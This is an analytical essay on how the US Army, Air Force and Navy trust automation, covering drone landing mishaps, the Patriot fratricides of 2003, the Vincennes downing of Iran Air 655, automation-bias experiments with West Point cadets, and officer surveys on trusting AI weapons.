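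These figures are shares of accidents and do not show how often each drone crashed. The Air Force data also cover only Class A mishaps, while the Army data include smaller accidents. A hard landing that damaged a Predator less severely would therefore not appear in the Air Force data.

In the five years to fiscal 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.0 for the U-2 spy plane and 1.6 for the A-10 attack aircraft. Jaussi and Hoffmann object that these aircraft were at very different stages of service. The Predator fleet had flown about 17,000 hours when the period began and the A-10 fleet 3.8 million, and mishap rates generally fall as an aircraft type accumulates hours.

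Neither crewed aircraft is a good test of automatic landing. A fair test would compare the Predator with the Gray Eagle after the same number of flight hours, counting the same classes of mishap. Even then, the Gray Eagle would have an advantage because it was designed later and its builders could learn from the Predator. The Shadow is a poor substitute for the Gray Eagle because it weighed about a seventh as much as the Predator, flew much shorter missions and stopped on arresting cables.

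### Pilot culture as an explanation

Two Air Force officers, Robert Kinney and David Rayman, argue for the cultural explanation in War Room, an Army War College publication. They write that the service's fighter and bomber pilots looked down on drones. When Navy officers briefed an Air Force general and his staff on the Predator in the 1990s, the staff reacted with "scoffing laughs". Congress later told the Air Force to train enlisted pilots for all its drones, but the Air Force let them fly only the Global Hawk. The Global Hawk is unarmed and flown by computer, so officers kept the drones that most resembled combat aircraft. An Army sergeant who flew drones in Iraq told The Register that "previous training in crewed aircraft is irrelevant" to the job.

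The Global Hawk also counts against the explanation that the Air Force generally distrusted automation while the Army trusted it. It first flew in 1998, and its computer handled every phase of flight, including landing, while the crew monitored it. The Air Force had therefore accepted automatic landing on one large drone years before Young accused it of resisting automatic landing on another. The Army, meanwhile, had people land the Hunter by hand.

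Perhaps Air Force pilots objected only to automating drones that they flew much like ordinary aircraft. That would fit the decision on enlisted pilots, but pilots also had a practical reason to distrust the Predator's automation. Research that Williams summarizes found that the head-up display did not show whether the autopilot was on. Pilots could not override the autopilot with the flight controls, and needed about seven seconds to switch it off through four menus. The autopilot could also command maneuvers extreme enough to overstress the aircraft. A pilot who didn't want this system in control near the ground may have trusted it about as much as it deserved.

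Culture probably influenced which officers flew drones and how much money the programs received. The evidence that culture also determined the landing method is weak. It comes mainly from critics of the service, and Young did not identify who was resisting or why.

### The Army's mishaps from 2019 to 2021

The Army's drones continued to have mishaps after it adopted automatic landing, many of them caused by human error. Writing for the Army's safety center, Koch (2021) reports in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* that mishap rates for both the Shadow and the Gray Eagle rose in fiscal years 2019 to 2021. Human error accounted for 40 percent of Shadow mishaps in those years, up from 17 percent in the previous three. It accounted for an average of 41 percent of Gray Eagle mishaps over five years, slightly more than the 36 percent the Pentagon had reported for the Predator.

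These figures do not show that Army operators were worse than Air Force pilots. The Army figure includes less serious mishaps, and the human share depends heavily on who classifies the mishaps. In the studies that Jaussi and Hoffmann review, estimates of that share for Air Force drones range from 42 to 79 percent. The human share also rises when the machinery becomes more reliable, even if people make no more mistakes.

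Koch's examples are more informative than the percentages. In each one, the crew made a mistake in preparing or supervising the automation, not in landing, and no landing system could correct it. One crew failed to load terrain data into the control station, and the aircraft flew into the ground. Another ignored an ice warning. A third set up the lost-link instructions incorrectly, so the aircraft ran out of fuel. A fourth launched a Shadow in the wrong flight mode, and it pitched down immediately after takeoff.

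Shadow crews may also have been getting less practice. The fleet's flying fell from about 77,000 hours in fiscal 2017 to about 31,000 in fiscal 2021. Its rate of less serious mishaps nearly doubled over the same period, even though the aircraft had landed itself since before 2004. Koch blames poor training, weak supervision and neglected checklists.

### The Reaper lands itself

In September 2018, General Atomics announced that the Air Force had made its first automatic landing with the current model of the Reaper. This was more than nine years after Young's criticism and six months after the Air Force retired the Predator. General Atomics, which developed the landing system, said it would improve safety, allow landings in stronger crosswinds and let crews divert to other airfields, according to ASDNews' *USAF Completes 1st Auto-Land Using MQ-9 Block 5* (2018).

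Rio Rosado's *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test* reports that operational test pilots first tried the automatic takeoff and landing system in February 2021. According to Air Combat Command, they had shown by July that a crew could use it over a satellite link without specialists at the runway. An attack squadron began using it the next month.

The Air Force wanted automatic landing mainly so it could spread its aircraft among small bases, where an enemy would find them harder to target, rather than to prevent the crashes that worried Young. Hand landing required a crew and control station at each base. Automatic landing made the satellite delay tolerable, so the crew flying the mission could land the aircraft too. In a 2023 exercise, the Air Force sent 10 maintainers and a pallet and a half of equipment to receive two Reapers. Such deployments had previously needed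 about 55 maintainers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*.

The Air Force has removed the second crew from drone landings, but the aircrew still supervises every landing and can intervene. In March 2026, retired Brigadier General Houston Cantwell, a former Reaper commander, said in *Air Force reactivates Reaper drone squadron at Nevada base* (Nieberg, 2026) that ordinary crews could now take off and land by satellite from anywhere in the world.

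The new system also made a new kind of crash possible. In February 2024, a Reaper pilot in Africa started an automatic takeoff but left the manual throttle at idle, contrary to the checklist. The computer applied full power and the aircraft climbed normally. After 21 seconds the pilot switched to manual control, and the engine dropped toward idle. The pilot began to raise the throttle 22 seconds later, too late to prevent the crash, and the $25.8 million aircraft hit the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa* reports that investigators blamed the pilot for the missed step and the slow response. They also noted that the squadron was used to switching to manual control at low altitude because of airspace limits at its home base. During a manual takeoff the same mistake would have been obvious, because an aircraft at idle would not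 have left the runway.

The squadron that taught crews to land the Reaper by hand made its last such flights on May 22, 2025. *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW* (O'Shea, 2026) quotes one member who was sad that "the skill I had honed so carefully was being thrust aside". The squadron retrained in 18 weeks, grew, and flew its first combat missions that October. Its crews may have found the loss of their specialty easier to accept because they gained the missions that other squadrons had always flown.

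## Automatic air defense in the US Army and the US Navy

Patriot and Aegis are air defense systems that can detect an aircraft or missile, classify it and fire at it without a person's approval. The Army operates Patriot from land batteries, and the Navy operates Aegis from warships. If the Army trusts automation more than the other services do, as the dispute over landing drones suggested, that difference should also appear in how the Army and Navy use these systems, where a mistake can kill people within minutes.

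Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that it does. Their study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, describes an Army bias toward the system and a Navy bias toward the human. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after the system misclassified them. In 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although their system's data contradicted what they believed about it. The details of the cases only partly support this contrast between the services.

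### Modes and who sets them

Both systems have similar levels of automation, from manual operation to automatic fire. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code.

| Function | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Operators label each radar track as friend, unknown or hostile, using its location, speed, emissions and IFF reply | The same |
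| Automatic identification | The crew activates rules that query, label or delete tracks | The system labels tracks |
| Recommended targets | The system flags threats, and people decide whether to fire | Semi-automatic mode: the system flags and ranks threats, and people decide whether to fire |
| Automatic fire | The system fires at tracks that meet set parameters unless someone stops it | Automatic mode: the same |

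When people must authorize each shot, the system is at about level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Automatic fire is at level 6.

The Navy calls the Aegis rules "doctrine", and a crew can activate the identification rules separately or together, so a commander can decide in advance which tasks to automate. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes that system's automatic mode as closer to all or nothing. He writes that operators in that mode have few points at which they can influence an engagement. They mostly monitor the system and can veto its actions. Some of the apparent difference between the services may therefore come from the machines they use.

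The services also place authority at different levels. On the Vincennes, Captain Will Rogers signed the ship's battle orders, rearranged the watch for the Persian Gulf and turned the firing key himself. Patriot crews worked within Army guidance on modes and theater-wide rules of engagement, and the Air Force had operational control of their units.

Army guidance on the automatic mode has also changed. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and early studies suggested that its rules could not handle ambiguous tracks in crowded airspace. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for people to direct each step of an engagement. The Army left the war confident in the automatic mode, and its 2002 manual made that mode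 the default. Because the Army reversed its view within two decades, a lasting "Army culture" is a poor explanation for either position.

### The Tornado and the F-18

A Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, killing both crew members, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Patriot batteries had no assigned role against aircraft in that war, but their rules allowed them to fire at such missiles in self-defense.

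The system displayed the Tornado as a missile attacking the operators, who had about a minute to decide. The Tornado's IFF had failed, so the aircraft sent no reply that would have contradicted the label. Its crew had no warning of the failure because the equipment seemed to them to be working (FlightGlobal, 2004). The battery was operating autonomously, but this term referred to its communications and does not mean that the machine fired by itself. Kahn and colleagues say that a person confirmed the wrong target in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, which presumably include this one. If so, it was a commission error like those Skitka's students made.

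British and US accounts emphasized different causes. British defense minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification of the aircraft, but that no single cause was to blame. The British inquiry also criticized the system's classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the crew's training. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

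After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered them to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. The precaution failed in April, as Hawley describes:

1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."
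3. The director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired.
4. The interceptor turned on its own seeker near the expected target, where there was no missile. It found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and based on hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He believes they never knew for certain that they were firing at an aircraft.

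Automation bias only partly describes this accident. The director trusted a false track but did not knowingly approve a shot. Commanders had tried to put a human in the loop, but the order that released the weapon sounded like an order to get ready. Better knowledge of the modes, or a separate command to fire, might have saved White even if everyone had trusted Patriot just as much.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, blamed three wider problems. The military's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defense units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software, an approach that suited heavy missile attacks better than the war the Army was fighting.

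The board's figures show why the last problem mattered. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. The two mistakes were 18 percent of its engagements, but only one per 20,500 sorties. Keeping that share below 1 percent with the same traffic and number of missiles would have required no more than about one mistake per 450,000 sorties. These rates treat each sortie as one chance of a mistake, although an aircraft can pass several batteries. With the same air traffic but 900 enemy missiles, two mistakes would have been 0.2 percent of engagements. Whether it is reasonable to trust the same system can therefore depend on how many enemy missiles there are relative to friendly sorties.

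### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. It left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. In the table, times are in Greenwich Mean Time and distances are in nautical miles.

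| Time | Distance | Aegis data | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | New track, replying with IFF code 6760 in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | Climbing through 6,160 feet, same code | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | Climbing through about 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
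| 06:52 | 20 | Climbing through about 10,000 feet | Rogers decides to wait |
| 06:53 | 15 | Climbing through about 11,000 feet | Soon afterwards, a petty officer begins reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | Climbing through 12,950 feet | Rogers fires two missiles |

All 290 people on board died. Rogers had learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation as head of Central Command, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

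The mistaken identification began when the identification supervisor pointed an IFF query at the aircraft as it took off. The query's coverage area did not follow the aircraft automatically, and the supervisor left it over the airport for almost 90 seconds. The indicator then showed a military code associated with Iranian F-14s, probably from an aircraft on the ground. A sailor also checked the flight schedule and found no matching flight, partly because of the darkness in the control room, the delay and a time-zone difference, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

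The petty officer who reported a descent had a console readout that should have shown the altitude rising, so a display fault does not explain the reports. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts data to fit it. Investigators also thought the petty officer might have confused range with altitude. The anti-air officer sitting beside Rogers passed the reports on without checking a nearby readout. That officer testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom the officer knew to be reliable.

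The official investigation supports Kahn and colleagues' statement that Aegis showed the aircraft climbing, but not their statement that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Its data showed a steady climb and a Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft can send. These data were available on individual consoles, but the large screens in front of Captain Rogers could not show altitude in real time. They showed the label "F-14", which a crew member had added. Investigators could not recover what Rogers had selected on his own console.

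The crew therefore trusted a misleading indicator and each other, and failed to check better data. This was not a case of a crew overruling a machine that had identified the aircraft as an airliner, so it is weak evidence that Navy officers distrusted automation.

The senior officers also disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe argued that correct information would probably not have changed the outcome, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching during a battle without answering warnings. If Crowe was right, the case provides little evidence about trust in machines. However, he had a stake in that conclusion, because he had told the public that the airliner was diving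 and outside its air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported.

Fogarty recommended no discipline. Crist issued a letter of censure to the anti-air officer, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Fogarty and Crowe asked for changes to the machine, including showing altitude on the large screens. Fogarty also wanted the Navy to find a way to make the IFF query follow a selected aircraft, and to add civilian flight patterns to training.

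### Weighing the comparison between services

Kahn and colleagues have good evidence from the 2002 manual, the Defense Science Board and Hawley that the Army encouraged reliance on Patriot. For the Navy, they note that several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. They also quote a 1991 training manual that warns of faulty IFF equipment. That manual appeared three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it cannot show what the ship's crew had learned, and it may have been a reaction to the disaster. It also tells sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get the correct IFF reply, a rule that would not have saved the Tornado, whose transponder was silent.

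The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same aircraft. Some of them thought it was a commercial flight, and their captain judged it no threat. Both ships were in the Navy, so Navy training cannot explain why the Vincennes fired and the Sides did not. The Sides had the easier decision, because the airliner was not heading toward it and the ship was not fighting gunboats.

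The missions differed as much as the organizations. Patriot's main job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, possibly with chemical warheads, and waiting for a person could mean missing them. The Vincennes faced small boats and a suspected fighter, and its crew had several minutes to gather information. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, in 1987, and intelligence had warned of an attack over the July 4 weekend. Such conditions would give any crew a strong reason to fire early, whatever its view of automation. Both systems were also used outside the settings that had shaped their design. Patriot's automatic mode ran in skies full of friendly aircraft, and Aegis operated close to an airport instead of on the open ocean.

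Crew seniority could explain some of the Navy's preference for human decisions. Rogers was a captain, and his anti-air officer had served on the ship for five years, whereas the Army had used less experienced Patriot crews after 1991. But the senior officers on the Vincennes still did not check their information. Rogers had moved his best anti-air officer to his side and left a less experienced one in the post that normally coordinated the ship's air defense. Crist thought this had removed a check on the reports.

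The Army had two mistaken shootdowns and the Navy one, which is too few to compare the services. Two to one is the most even split possible for three accidents, so it would not show a difference in risk even if the services had equal exposure. Their exposure also differed. Patriot had about 60 batteries in Iraq and neighboring countries in 2003, including those of allies, while the Vincennes was one ship in one of the first battles involving Aegis. A useful comparison would need the number of times each system tracked friendly or civilian aircraft under similar threats.

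The Army's organizational choices help explain the Patriot losses, because the Army chose the system's default mode and decided how to train its crews. The case that the Navy's different culture caused the Vincennes disaster is much weaker. The clearest sign of a bias toward trusting people over automation is the anti-air officer's testimony, which comes from one person under extreme stress.

### Patriot training after 2003

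In a 1992 paper, Hawley had warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode, but he says the warning had no effect. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley then led the Army's study of what had gone wrong. His account is partly personal because the Army had ignored his advice, but the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about trust in the software.

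Hawley found that training was too short and relied on "rote drills". Instructors focused on certifying crews for the rotation, so operators learned procedures without learning when the machine was likely to be wrong. After 1991 the Army had also cut training and crew experience, apparently because of the common belief that more automation requires less expertise. Hawley argues that it often requires more, since supervisors must understand a complex system well enough to step in during its rare failures. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". US policy on such weapons requires human control, but he says this could mean little more in practice than having someone at the console.

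The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley is less sure this would work, because people are poor at watching a machine for hours and then intervening within seconds. He would still keep the automatic mode, since a mass missile attack could overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot. He proposes training crews on hard cases so that they learn when they can trust the system and when they need to check it.

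By 2017 the Army had made some of these changes. It accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions, and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the system's classifications. But it had not lengthened training much, and it still reassigned operators before they became experts. Hawley reports that similar incidents still happened in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

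The most drastic change came from the Air Force. After the F-18 was lost, it withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defense. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile could arrive before anyone obtained permission, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the order was not tested. The Air Force still held authority over every Patriot shot in 2017, regardless of what the crews thought of the system.

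## Army officers and cadets given AI targeting advice

The Patriot and Aegis accidents involved different machines and threats, so they are weak evidence of how readily military people in general follow automated advice. An experiment can give everyone the same task and the same mistakes to catch. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers, with members of the public. The two groups reported nearly the same trust in AI, but the cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often.

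Military training may change how people use a machine without changing how much they say they trust it, in which case surveys of trust would not detect the effect. The experiment gives some support to this, though the cadets may have done better mainly because they were better at the task.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practiced for five rounds, learning after each whether they had been right. Ten test rounds followed, most of which went like this:

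1. The participant had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.
2. An adviser gave its own identification. The researchers described it as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.
3. The participant kept or changed the first answer.

The advice was randomly right about half the time and wrong the rest. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood. Five of the ten rounds were easy, meaning participants could check the advice against a guide. In the hardest rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could be sure of the answer.

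The 236 cadets took part in May 2025, after the director of their compulsory international relations course invited 529. The public sample was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. They took the same test in 2022, as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Both groups also rated their agreement with seven statements about AI, such as that it is exciting or sinister. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.61 among the cadets and 0.59 among the public. Kahn and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but they counted each person ten times in their test, once for every round. Had they counted each person once, the difference would have fallen just short of significance.

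The cadets and the public differed on whether AI is more accurate than humans, which their average trust scores don't show. More cadets disagreed than agreed, by 6.9 percentage points, while among the public agreement led by 26.6 points. The cadets were also more enthusiastic about AI's benefits, which raised their average. A question about accuracy alone might therefore have predicted their behavior better than the whole scale. The trust score did not predict which participants would follow wrong AI advice, although the attitudes of online workers did in Beck's experiment.

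### Three ways to count the errors

Cadets showed automation bias in 3.9 percent of the easy rounds with AI advice, and members of the public in 9.0 percent, meaning that they changed a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice. The advice was right in about half of those rounds, so this error was impossible in them.

Kahn and colleagues also ran an analysis limited to the easy rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong, adjusting for differences between the groups. In that analysis, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. It still includes people who had already chosen the same wrong answer as the AI and so had no right answer to give up.

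The last row of the table shows the estimated rate among people whose first answer was right. The estimate assumes that both groups did as well in the easy rounds as they did during practice, when the cadets got 77 percent right and the public 52 percent.

| Rounds counted | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Easy rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
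| Easy rounds with wrong AI advice and a right first answer, estimated | About 10% | About 35% |

The gap between the groups grows as the count focuses more closely on the cases that matter, where the person is right and the machine is wrong. The last row is only an estimate, and the whole comparison depends on 20 errors by cadets.

The study's figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. The researchers conclude that West Point's training may reduce automation bias without making cadets more willing to accept correct advice.

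The counts make this conclusion doubtful. Cadets had about 258 easy rounds with correct AI advice, and the study classifies 229 of them as aversion. If these were all real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in at least 89 percent of those rounds, but they had got only 23 percent wrong in practice. The public's count has the same problem, at 718 of about 796 rounds. Both counts almost certainly include rounds in which people already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

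The rates of about 45 percent therefore come mostly from the study's design, since half the advice was correct and most people kept their first answer. Treating these rates as a measure of aversion is a mistake, and it also undermines the study's finding that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

### Why the cadets made fewer errors

The public scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than chance. Someone who had just learned from five rounds of feedback that they were guessing had good reason to defer to an AI that had "undergone extensive testing", but the study counts this deference as automation bias whenever the AI was wrong. The AI was right half the time, so always copying it would have lowered the accuracy of an average member of the public by only about 2 percentage points, and that of an average cadet by about 27.

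The cadets still made fewer errors when the comparison was adjusted for practice scores, trust, knowledge of AI, age and sex. Practice scores also did not predict errors. This is evidence that skill does not fully explain the difference, but five practice rounds measure skill poorly. Someone guessing in every round would get at least four right about 19 percent of the time, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the difference in skill.

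The groups also differed in ways the analysis did not adjust for. The cadets were at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, including China, Russia and Japan. The cadets took the test three years later, when AI tools were much more familiar. They may also have tried harder, because the task resembled work they expected to do and their course director had asked them to take part.

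Kahn and colleagues suggest that training helped. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". They acknowledge that the experiment cannot prove this because it had no comparison group of untrained cadets. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, overstates what the study could show. A better test would randomly assign some cadets to a course on AI, then use aircraft hard enough to identify that trained and untrained cadets started with similar scores.

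Cadets were also more likely to change their answers when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it was still in testing (4.6 percent). Members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. The study's summary table gives overall rates about twice as high, so only the comparison is safe to use. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it could not help anyone here because the tested adviser was wrong just as often.

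The cadets changed their answers about as often with AI advice (6.5 percent of rounds) as with human advice (6.1 percent), so they seem to have been cautious about advice in general. They were better at the task and so had less reason to hand it over, which is consistent with Lee and Moray's work on self-confidence.

The participants are students with an average age of 22, and most have never made a targeting decision under fire. Michael Horowitz, a co-author and former Pentagon official, told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment also could not test omission errors.

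### Knowledge of AI

Another explanation for the cadets' results comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the survey that supplied the public sample. Horowitz and Kahn propose that people who know nothing about AI avoid it, those who know a little rely on it too much, and those who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence.

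The researchers combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a score from 0 to 1. Their model predicts that 20 percent of people with the lowest score will change their answer after AI advice. The predicted share rises to 25 percent for people with scores in the middle and falls to 16 percent for those with the highest score.

The curve measures willingness to change an answer, not over-reliance. A person who corrected a mistake on the AI's advice counted the same as one who gave up a right answer. A fall from 25 to 16 percent could mean experts resist bad advice, or that they ignore good advice too.

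The curve is also uncertain at the highest scores. In the model, the log-odds of changing an answer differ between a person with score *x* and a person with score 0 by 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*², which peaks when *x* is about 0.42. The model predicts 16 percent only when *x* is 1, and nobody in the survey scored above 0.9. At 0.9 the prediction is about 19 percent, almost the same as for people with no background in AI. The survey provided little data on experts, since only 25 of its roughly 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly.

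Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets, whose AI scores averaged 0.41, were further along the curve toward good calibration. The survey's raw averages support this, because switching peaked at a score of about 0.2 and had begun to fall by 0.4. But the model puts the peak almost exactly at the cadets' average, which would mean that cadets should have been especially willing to change their answers. The two studies weighted the score slightly differently, but not by enough to resolve the conflict. In the cadet experiment, a person's AI score did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. Knowledge of AI is therefore a weak explanation for the difference between cadets and the public.

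### What War College officers trust

Senior officers have more influence than cadets over which systems the military buys and how it uses them. Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College in October 2023. The military draws its future generals and admirals from these schools. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, and they were not a representative sample (Lushenko, 2024, *Trust but verify*).

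Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a fictional war against a powerful enemy. The descriptions varied nine features at random, and the officers rated their trust in each technology from 1 to 5. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated how much each feature changed them.

| Change in the description | Change in trust |
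|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| Highest precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| Gathering intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Removing the human reduced officers' trust, but by less than a third as much as the highest number of civilian deaths did. Officers trusted systems under shared control more than manually operated ones. Whether the technology worked on the ground, in the air or in space did not clearly affect trust, nor did its use by China or Russia.

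The officers' ratings were milder than the skepticism about working with AI that Lushenko describes. Fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, where 0.5 is neutral. Only systems that caused the most civilian deaths fell below neutral, at 0.47. Some officers expressed stronger views in their comments, including one who wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

Civilian deaths had a large effect partly because the survey told officers how many people had died before they rated the technology. In a war, they would have to decide whether to trust a system before they knew the result. A low rating for a system that has already killed more than a thousand civilians may also express moral disapproval more than doubt about its reliability.

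### Approving systems they do not trust

In a separate experiment that month, Lushenko asked officers at the same colleges about trust and support. Each read about an AI technology used for either battlefield tactics or overall strategy, overseen by either a person or a machine. A comparison group read a description that specified neither the use nor the oversight. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports that trust was lowest for strategic decisions under machine oversight, at 18.8 percent below the comparison group. Under human oversight, trust for strategic decisions was 10.5 percent below the comparison group.

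Support, by contrast, was highest for tactical decisions under machine oversight, and officers supported this use significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they expected such systems to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it, and felt obliged to accept a kind of warfare they did not like. Officers who worried about falling behind other countries also trusted AI more. This seems to conflict with the other survey, where use by rivals made no difference. Officers who already favor AI may be more likely to worry about falling behind, which would explain the discrepancy.

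An officer can reasonably support a system without trusting it. If the enemy's drones react in seconds, an unreliable automatic defense may be better than a reliable person who is too slow. The same reasoning led the Army to use Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles. So low trust among surveyed officers does not show that they will oppose removing people from a decision. But the survey measured support in principle, and none of the officers had to approve a real weapon.

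### Other cadets, soldiers and countries

Cadets elsewhere were less cautious than those at West Point appeared to be. In November 2023, Lushenko gave the same descriptions to nearly 500 students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. Lushenko reports that they trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, especially if those systems contributed a lot to the mission.

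Lushenko asked students what they would trust, while Kahn and colleagues watched what cadets did, so the two studies don't establish that West Point produces more careful officers than civilian universities do. West Point cadets might also have given trusting answers to Lushenko's questions, and Lushenko's students might have caught most of the AI's errors in the aircraft task. A study that gave both groups both tests could show whether one is more careful.

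Soldiers' views also depend on their jobs. In a 2017 study that Lushenko describes, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed US troops who direct air strikes from the ground and found that they preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones when friendly troops were under fire. US drone operators, who fly the drones that troops on the ground rely on, disputed the findings.

Evidence from other countries is limited. Lushenko cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues, which found that senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College considered much the same factors as the American officers. Researchers have also surveyed Australian and Korean soldiers, mostly to describe their attitudes rather than to test what causes them. These studies don't show whether officers from different countries would respond alike to wrong advice from an AI.

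### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment without approving every shot, by deciding where, when and under what rules to use a weapon that then selects its own targets.

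Most new weapons of that kind need approval from senior officials before formal development begins and again before they enter service. Each time, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree. The directive exempts some defensive systems that operators supervise, including the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if the military need is urgent.

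The directive appears to have been in force until at least mid-2026. Kahn and colleagues cited it in May as a current policy that ensures human oversight. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed an update because people could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The definitions determine which weapons need senior approval.

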